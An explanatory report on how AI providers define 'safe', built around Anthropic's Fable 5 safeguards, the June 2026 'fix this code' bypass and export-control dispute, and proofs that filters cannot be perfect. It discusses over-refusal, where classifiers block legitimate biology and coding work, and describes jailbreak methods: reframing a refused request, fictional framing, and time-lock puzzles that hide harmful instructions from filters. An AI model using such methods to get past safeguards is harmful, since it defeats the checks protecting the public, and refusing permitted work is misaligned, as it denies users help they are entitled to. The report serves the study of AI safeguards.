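# What "Safe" Means for an AI Model When Its Provider Cannot Reliably Tell Benign from Harmful Use

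## What do companies mean when they call a model safe?

AI safety refers to efforts to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) sorts these harms by who causes them. In misalignment, the AI system causes harm by pursuing goals its designers did not intend. In misuse, a person causes harm using the system as a tool, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters in a bank's name or a hacker has it write the code for a break-in. The remaining categories are accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and effects on society at large, such as mass unemployment. Misuse is the main reason for the refusals and filters that chatbot users encounter.

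This report is about large language models, which take in and produce text and increasingly also run programs and carry out long tasks. The company that offers a model, its provider, usually runs it on its own servers. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the provider receives mostly text.

### Three claims in one word

In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". A phrase like that can mean three different things.

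A company that calls a model safe may mean that the model refuses harmful requests. Testers check this by sending such requests and counting how often the model declines. The company may instead mean that the product, including the filters, monitoring and account rules around the model, is hard to misuse. Testers check this by attacking the whole product and recording how much misuse they achieve. Or the company may mean that releasing the model does not increase the amount of harm in the world. Refusals and failed attacks cannot establish this, because it depends on what people could already do without the model. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have, such as a search engine.

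A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A weak model that answers every question about explosives adds little harm if its answers are nonsense. A strong model might refuse nearly every request in a test and still help a few of its very many users do something they could not have done before.

Within days of Fable 5's release, a public dispute arose that involved two of these claims. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration.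 The bypass was evidence against the claim that the product is hard to misuse. Anthropic mostly defended the claim about harm in the world, using a comparison it ran itself. Both sides could have been right, since a bypass can defeat a model's safeguards without giving users anything they couldn't get from other models.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a hospital's system administrator pastes the patient portal's source code into the September 2026 version of Claude, Fable 5.1. The administrator wants the model to find any flaw that would let an outsider in, then write a program that exploits it, as proof for the hospital's managers.

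The administrator has already accepted a usage policy, the provider's written list of prohibited uses. Like any contract, the policy includes no check on how the model is actually used. It matters indirectly. According to Stamos, each large developer writes down its safety principles in a governing document and bases its later decisions about training and testing on it.

Refusal training also took place before the request arrived. Human annotators first write or select good answers to risky prompts, including polite refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and people mark the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns from many such judgements to predict which answer people would prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers with a high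 predicted score become more likely. After enough rounds, the model is likely to decline anything that resembles what the raters wanted declined. Anthropic uses a variant in which an AI evaluator replaces the human raters and judges answers using written principles called a constitution. Stamos points out that any blind spots in the principles or the evaluator spread into the trained model.

The result is a tendency that responds to the text of the conversation, including whatever users write about themselves. The administrator may add, "I run this server and have permission to test it." The model can take that into account but cannot check it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with version 5.1, reports that in tests the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another model in the family. It also gave undesirable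 answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company starts every conversation with standing safety instructions. So even the narrow claim that a model refuses harmful requests depends partly on the instructions its provider adds.

Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests or answers, and block those they score as dangerous. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then evaluates the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. This gives the classifiers more information than a single message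 would, but still only from one conversation.

Fable 5.1 accepts only the first half of the administrator's request. It may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which its predecessor's filters often prevented, but a request to write a working exploit triggers the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists exploit writing among the tasks that the safeguards still redirect, along with penetration testing, the trial break-ins that security firms carry out for their clients. The administrator's honesty makes no difference, because the company sets its restrictions by task. It also deliberately restricts some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin.

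The administrator still gets an answer to the second half, but from a different model. This is called fallback. For cybersecurity, the fallback model is the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published at the launch of Fable 5, says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic promises to tell users about the switch, but the notice can be easy to miss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

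With fallback, the safety claim is a comparison between two models. Because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on such tasks over Opus 4.8. That reasoning covers only the requests the classifiers catch, so someone who disguises a request well enough to pass them still gets help from Fable 5.1, the stronger model.

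Reviewing logs later can reveal misuse that is not apparent in a single conversation. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A question about login systems on Monday and one about hiding network traffic on Thursday may each look ordinary, and connecting them requires the account's history. Business customers objected, and Anthropic has since changed the policy for some of them. Under an arrangement it announced in September, the logs are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer does any human review by default. Until that arrangement became available, eligible customers could use the model with no retention. The new arrangement still includes automated misuse detection, but Anthropic's staff no longer routinely see these customers' history.

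If the review turns up abuse, the provider can suspend or close the account, but one person can have many accounts. According to Anthropic, companies that copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts.

### What no layer can observe

None of these layers can directly identify the user. When the export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, it suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Nationality is at least printed in a passport. It is harder to establish whether the administrator works for the hospital and whether the hospital has agreed to the test. The provider also cannot see or control what happens afterwards. The hospital may repair its portal, or somebody may use the program that night to copy patient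 records, and the conversation would be the same in both cases.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that sophisticated malicious actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

A filter that works from text alone therefore makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate request that the filter blocks. For example, a patient pastes in blood test results and asks what they mean, and the system hands the question to a weaker model because it concerns biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. Anthropic reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. The filter can also block programming requests. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to rewrite salmon, a widely used program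 for analysing gene activity, in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8, part of a line of models that had already helped Patro's laboratory with several such rewrites.

A false negative is a harmful request that the filter lets through. For example, a swindler asks for a polite letter reminding customers to confirm their bank details, and the filter allows it because a real bank might ask for the same letter. A company will tend to know much more about its false positives than its false negatives, because people like Patro complain and the swindler does not.

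Some users cause false negatives deliberately. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. For example, a user who has been refused instructions for opening a neighbour's lock might ask instead for a scene in a novel where a locksmith teaches an apprentice, with every step described. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one specific behaviour from universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of harmful tasks.

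Nearly all of the safeguards above depend on the provider running the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, or weights, and anyone can run and alter a copy. A student who downloads one of Meta's Llama models to a laptop can run it offline, with no server-side filter, no log and no account to close. Only the refusal training remains in the downloaded model, and Stamos notes that users can remove it.

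### Two products from one model

Anthropic's current line of models shows that "safe" can describe the safeguards around a model rather than the model itself. In April 2026 the company released the first model in the line, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. It said that a general release would have to wait for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In June it released a successor in two versions with the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was available to the vetted group. The arrangement still stands two updates later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Fable's general availability to its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent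 commentary, likewise finds no difference between the two apart from the safeguards.

Tests of version 5.1 give an idea of what the model can do without its filters. On ExploitBench, where a model must build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 attempts with its safeguards off. In biology, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Fable 5.1 has the same weights. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for it, saying that with the classifiers on it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

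Findings about misalignment carry over from one product to the other. Anthropic ran its alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and expected much the same results for Fable 5, because misaligned tendencies come from the weights, which the two products share. (The assessment overlaps with misuse, since it counts willingness to cooperate with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour.) Findings about resistance to misuse do not carry over, because so much of that resistance comes from the classifiers. Anthropic also considers Mythos acceptable with fewer filters for users it has vetted, so its judgement of what is safe to offer varies with the customer even when the model is the same.

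Calling Fable safe is therefore a claim about the safeguards between the public and a model that Anthropic would not release without them. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, notes that if people can easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable may carry the same risks that kept Mythos restricted. Anthropic accepts that no model is likely ever to be fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and fix the serious ones before anyone does great damage with them. On that reading, a provider can call its product safe without knowing anyone's intentions, just as a bank can call its vault secure. But a vault opens for the people entitled to it, whereas a classifier turned Patro away and might let in an attacker who writes like a biologist. If the provider has little to go on besides the text of a request, and the text leaves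 out the fact that makes the request harmful, it is debatable whether the public can learn anything about harm from the label "safe".

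## Why can the same request be innocent or harmful?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Companies were then investing heavily in testing models for harmful answers before release and in training them to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this work could only partly prevent misuse, because a model usually lacks the information needed to tell whether a use is harmful.

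### The argument from missing context

The argument starts from the premise that harm depends on context. In phishing, for example, a fraudster sends an email to get the reader to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to look at the attached file. Colleagues send each other such emails every day, and the words can be exactly the same because the harm is in the file.

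The next premise is that an adversary can hide the context from the model. The fraudster asks only for the email and attaches the file later. He needs no jailbreak, because a polite email about a deadline breaks no rule the model learned in training.

The model lacks the information to decide correctly whether a request is harmful, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers cannot leave it to judge misuse. To be certain that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Under any less strict rule, the model will refuse some honest marketers and help some fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from defences at the point of attack, such as scanners that check incoming email for dangerous links.

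They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. Even if a developer trained a model that never produced a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. This loophole would matter, since research they cite found that true but misleading posts on social media did about fifty times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. The same problem arises with cheating at school, because a model that receives an essay question has no information about whether a teacher set it as homework. In biology, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive in culture, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping one.

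Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. Their main example is sexual images of children, and they also mention copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. They originally included sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about consent. A developer can therefore block those images only by blocking all nudes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many developers are right to do so, but that a ban on writing emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the information to identify harmful use in both cases, but banning emails would prevent much more legitimate use.

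### Sometimes a model property

This correction brings their view close to that of their critic, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe. His reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model itself, and that at other times it is better to intervene in the system around the model or the setting in which people use it. Finding the right place takes skill, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements that rule out either kind of measure unhelpful.

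Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a model can tell a harmful use from a legitimate one, while O'Keefe asks where a developer should act. Much of their disagreement disappears once these questions are separated. A model that cannot recognise a phishing email may still be worth training to refuse requests for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they write that training models is not useless and that defences against misuse must lie "primarily" outside them. The remaining dispute is over how many harmful requests a model can recognise, like those for ransomware, and how many it cannot, like those for phishing emails.

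Cases differ in how much an attacker can leave out of a request and still get something useful, and in how many people have a legitimate need for the same output. A fraudster can get a good email without including anything suspicious in the request. Someone who wants finished ransomware has to ask for a program that locks files and demands money, which reveals most of the purpose, although asking for the parts separately would reveal less. Few people need working ransomware, while nearly everyone needs email. O'Keefe's position is strongest where the request reveals the purpose and few honest people need the answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the many other cases.

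Their first premise is also ordinary practice in older branches of engineering. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically looks at dangers apart from any particular application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A carmaker can limit the car to motorways in dry weather, but the provider of a public chatbot has not chosen the conditions in which people will use its answers. The closest it can come is to limit the chatbot's tasks or its customers.

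Setting such limits means judging which refusals do more good than harm, and people disagree about this. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests. The share favouring refusal ranged from 12.6 per cent, for a question about common gaslighting tactics, to 72.6 per cent, for a parent's request for a list of pornographic sites to block.

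### Four classes of cybersecurity request

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic publicly described what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It divides requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
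| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

Even prohibited techniques can be harmless in some contexts. Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual use, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading antivirus software. It prohibits them because they can do great harm and, on the whole, help attackers far more than defenders, without claiming to know what any particular user wants. O'Keefe defends this kind of intervention, although Anthropic makes it mostly in the classifiers around the model.

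The description of high-risk dual use is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. These activities are part of security professionals' daily work, and they look dangerous because they imitate real attacks. Anthropic says that only context distinguishes a legitimate request from a harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The hospital administrator's request for a patient portal exploit belongs in this class, and so does the same request from someone who wants to steal patient records. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it is meant to block both.

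Searching for vulnerabilities is also hard to classify because it can be low-risk or high-risk. Anthropic counts the search as low-risk if other widely available models or tools can find the vulnerability, and as high-risk if they can't easily find it, since Fable 5 would then be giving the user something new. But someone who submits a program for checking usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, and neither does the provider until the model has checked it. The same prompt can therefore be low-risk for one file and high-risk for another. Even for the same file, the classification might change within a few months because a competitor has released a better model.

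Anthropic also distinguishes between types of phishing. It prohibits phishing that delivers malicious software, but its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud without such software, though it says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. When a fraudster asks only for the text of an email, as in the 2024 essay, the request contains no sign of which type of fraud is intended, or that any fraud is intended.

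### Vaccines and snake venom

In phishing, the harmful part is a separate object that the attacker can hide. Biology is often harder because the dangerous step may be part of the beneficial work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A request for help growing it could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who wants to spread the disease, and both need much the same advice at this stage.

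Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, has a similar history. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about isolating such substances would have blocked some of this research, while one that allowed them all would also help poisoners. Even a complete and honest description of the experiment might not show whether the person asking is a researcher or a poisoner, because the difference lies in what they do with the substance afterwards.

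Part of the 2024 essay's discussion of biology is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information needed to create pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Anthropic now reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others, and that it could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. The case for blocking whole topics is therefore stronger, because a false negative could do more harm and harmful requests are no easier to recognise.

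Better classifiers can still help with some requests. For its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, described benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now usually get through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The update helped most with requests whose text gives good evidence that they are harmless, which a vaccine researcher's question often doesn't.

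### "Fix this code"

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 began with two ways of asking for almost the same work. The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic had sent her the Amazon researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

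According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberately planted ones. They gave the code to three models, Opus, Mythos and Fable 5, and told them to check it for security problems. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

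A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) observes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same procedure to find vulnerabilities. The scripts that test a patch are also dual use. Such a test often attempts the attack that the patch is supposed to stop, so running it on an unpatched copy shows that the attack succeeds. This may be why Moussouris describes patch tests where Anthropic describes, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

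Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called helping them do this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that could no longer reveal flaws in this way would also be worse at repairing them.

The US government reacted very differently. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials to share its findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday afternoon Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it would need a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available outside the United States or to any foreign national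 inside it. By about ten that night, all users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. When it brought Fable 5 back, the company reported that it had later compared weaker models and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the single exploit demonstration. About a hundred security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good, but "not uniquely good", at finding and exploiting flaws.

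### The government's reasons

Officials were less concerned with these particular flaws than with the barrier the researchers had got past. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises his account, in which the technique defeated the guardrails separating the consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. A serious hole in those guardrails could give the public capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for a vetted group.

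This also explains why officials did not act against the weaker models that could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that those models fell short of the capability level Mythos had set. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the controls, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. On this reasoning, even a short delay would have been useful.

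Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, a danger Lutnick named in his letter. Anthropic already barred foreign adversaries from its most advanced models, but a provider that can't reliably identify its users can't be certain that such a ban works.

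The government also blamed Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said that officials had asked the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But people close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known of the planned release and had not objected, and that on the Friday it gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without explaining the threat. A source close to the company also denies, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything. Most of these statements come from unnamed people with an interest in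 the outcome, so readers can't tell from the public record who was unreasonable.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He denied that it was based on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler referred to the government's independent assessments of frontier models and confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

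Some observers suspected other motives. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible, but thought that a ban on all foreign access would need to rest on the claim that Anthropic's guardrails were insufficient, which the two sides disagreed about.

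Amazon's demonstration was weak evidence for the claim. If much less capable models can produce the same results, it did not show Fable 5 giving anyone a new ability. But Anthropic's defence is also limited, because the code contained flaws that were publicly known or that the researchers had planted. A much harder test would be to ask for the same fix in a program with an undiscovered flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Repairing that flaw would also reveal it, and Anthropic's own scheme classes the discovery of such flaws as high-risk. The comparison with weaker models shows that the bypass did little in the cases Amazon tried, but not how much it would have done in others. The government's worry was reasonable, but the public evidence did not establish that it was justified.

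### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier before there was agreement on whether the behaviour was a fault. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

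The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. A further Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the next day some agencies had cleared Fable 5 for release, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July.

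The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this is defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open-weight models.

Her claim that nobody could fix the behaviour was wrong if taken literally, since Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely. She was right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, but outsiders can't tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile, or how much defenders lost, because Anthropic published a rate for the blocked technique and none for the additional harmless requests affected. The 99 per cent figure also covers only one technique, so it is little evidence about other ways of wording the request.

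The boundary has since moved again. Fable 5.1 allows roughly the same source code searches that Fable 5 refused to do for Amazon's researchers.

### Missing information and unused information

One of the two problems in the "fix this code" case is that Fable 5 treated similar requests differently. Both requests included vulnerable code and required the model to look for the vulnerabilities, but it refused when the request mentioned security and complied when it didn't. The system had all the information it needed to recognise that the requests involved similar work, and Anthropic could train a classifier to catch the one that didn't mention security.

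Neither request included the user's purpose. A maintainer who wants to protect a program and an intruder who wants to break into it can submit the same file with the same three words. A classifier can learn to treat both wordings alike, but it will still either help both people or refuse both.

Models do not always act on signs that a request is harmful. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with misleading practices. In one example, a user wants a more concise description of a study's methods that leaves out the use of synthetic training images. The researchers rewrote such requests to change one characteristic at a time while keeping the misconduct the same, using 50 requests for each characteristic. The models still recognised the rewritten requests as misconduct in at least 94 per cent of cases, but they often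 helped anyway. When the researchers turned requests to do something into questions about whether it was acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52 to 88 per cent.

Part of this rise may reflect the change of task, since disapproving of a practice is easier than refusing a user who wants help with it. Still, the models clearly had enough information to refuse more often than they did. In the synthetic images example, the request describes the misleading omission, so a model needs little information about the person asking. Better training could plausibly reduce such failures without turning away many honest researchers.

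This distinction affects how to interpret a test of refusals. If a model helps with a request that openly describes wrongdoing, the developer has something to correct. If it helps with "fix this code", it may have correctly helped a defender. Counting both as failures would push the developer to make the model refuse more defenders, while counting neither would hide mistakes the developer could have prevented.

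A user may explain the purpose of a request, as the hospital administrator does by claiming to have permission. This explanation helps the provider tell a maintainer from an intruder only if the provider can check it, or if an intruder would find it harder than a maintainer would to write a convincing one.

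## Is reliable filtering impossible in principle?

A filter cannot recover a purpose that the user leaves out of a request. Computer scientists have also proved limits that hold even when the text contains everything that makes it harmful. Some of these results concern what an algorithm can compute at all, and others what it can compute in the time available. Others concern people who combine harmless answers into a harmful one. Each result depends on assumptions, some of which fit real chatbots better than others.

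### What no algorithm can decide

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues describe a filter as a function that returns permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. The provider's rule for what is permitted can be syntactic, based on the characters themselves (such as a list of banned words), or semantic, based on what the text means or does (such as a ban on malicious software).

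A computer can easily check text for banned words. For rules about what a program does, Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose a company had a perfect checker for programs that delete a user's files. An engineer takes a harmless program that searches for a number with some rare property, and adds a line that deletes all files once the search ends. The new program deletes files only if the search ends, so the checker's verdict reveals whether the search ends. The engineer could use the same method to find out whether any harmless program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

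*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a perfect filter is possible, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite string of characters, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. Such an algorithm can itself serve as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could decide whether the policy forbids a given string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the filter blocks it.

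If no algorithm can decide the policy, every filter makes infinitely many errors. If a filter made only finitely many, an engineer could correct them with a lookup table to get a perfect filter.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong in practice, because it might misjudge only programs that almost nobody asks for. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error. Real outputs also have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. For a fixed set of forbidden strings of limited length, a perfect filter exists in principle because it only has to look up each output in a finite list, although that list would be too long for anyone to write.

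Glukhov and colleagues therefore add an argument that covers outputs of limited length. Two friends could agree that "the roses are late this year" stands for some forbidden sentence, and anyone without their code book would see only a remark about roses. The argument assumes that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter reads only the output and has no information about which codes the recipient knows. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so the filter would have to forbid the permitted text as well. To be consistent, the filter must block either everything or nothing.

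These assumptions are strict. The result does not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, which is where the user has to describe the code. Anthropic's classifiers evaluate conversations, not isolated answers.

The theorems do mean that no provider can truthfully guarantee that a general filter will catch every harmful program and block no harmless one. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for AI systems instead specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and kind of attacker it applies to. They also show that exact enforcement is sometimes possible while a program runs, because a monitor can stop it just before a forbidden action. For example, an operating system can intercept a command to delete a file without having to predict whether the program will issue it. A model provider can monitor programs this way on its own servers, but not code that users copy and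 run elsewhere.

Even a perfect analysis of the exploit would not show who is going to run it, so undecidability also does not explain why a filter fails on the hospital administrator's request.

### When the filter has less time than the model

Providers run filters on large amounts of traffic, so they want filters that use much less computing time than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether an attacker could exploit this difference. In their setting, the filter has much less computing time than the model and must pass ordinary users' prompts while rejecting prompts that lead to harmful output. Its developers can query the model without limit while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

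They prove that for some models no such filter exists. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a version in 1996 that works by repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two prime numbers to get a number n. Whoever wants to open the puzzle starts with a number r, squares it, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The solution is

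r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The sender can skip most of this work by using the two primes to calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16.

Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits, which nobody else can recover from n in any practical time. Cryptographers assume that anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers working in parallel do not help. Quantum computers would break this version, but newer time-lock puzzles use other problems that may withstand them.

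In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it, then hides the encrypted instruction in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. The attacker has a model write a question about, say, gardening, but uses the digits of the encrypted instruction in place of the random draws. Well-encrypted digits look random, so the question looks like any other the model might have written.

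The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the prompt from a real question about gardening. This method only works if innocent prompts vary enough for a message to be hidden in one.

Ball and colleagues extend this result in several directions:

| What the filter does | Which filters fail | What the proof assumes |
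|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Blocks prompts when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse |
| Blocks prompts when the model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| Blocks outputs | Efficient ones, even some that run for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
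| Rewrites prompts | Efficient ones limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

(Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It is the usual definition of a feasible computation.)

The result about outputs depends on the assumption that an answer can have harmful consequences that neither the model nor the filter can check beforehand. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise from the text.

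Each of the five results shows that filtering fails for at least one model. The model in the main proof is built to decode hidden puzzles, and in two of the others the model uses a key to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues accept that such behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, which cost over 60 million dollars. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence about any existing chatbot. The theorem matters most to a company that puts a filter around a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

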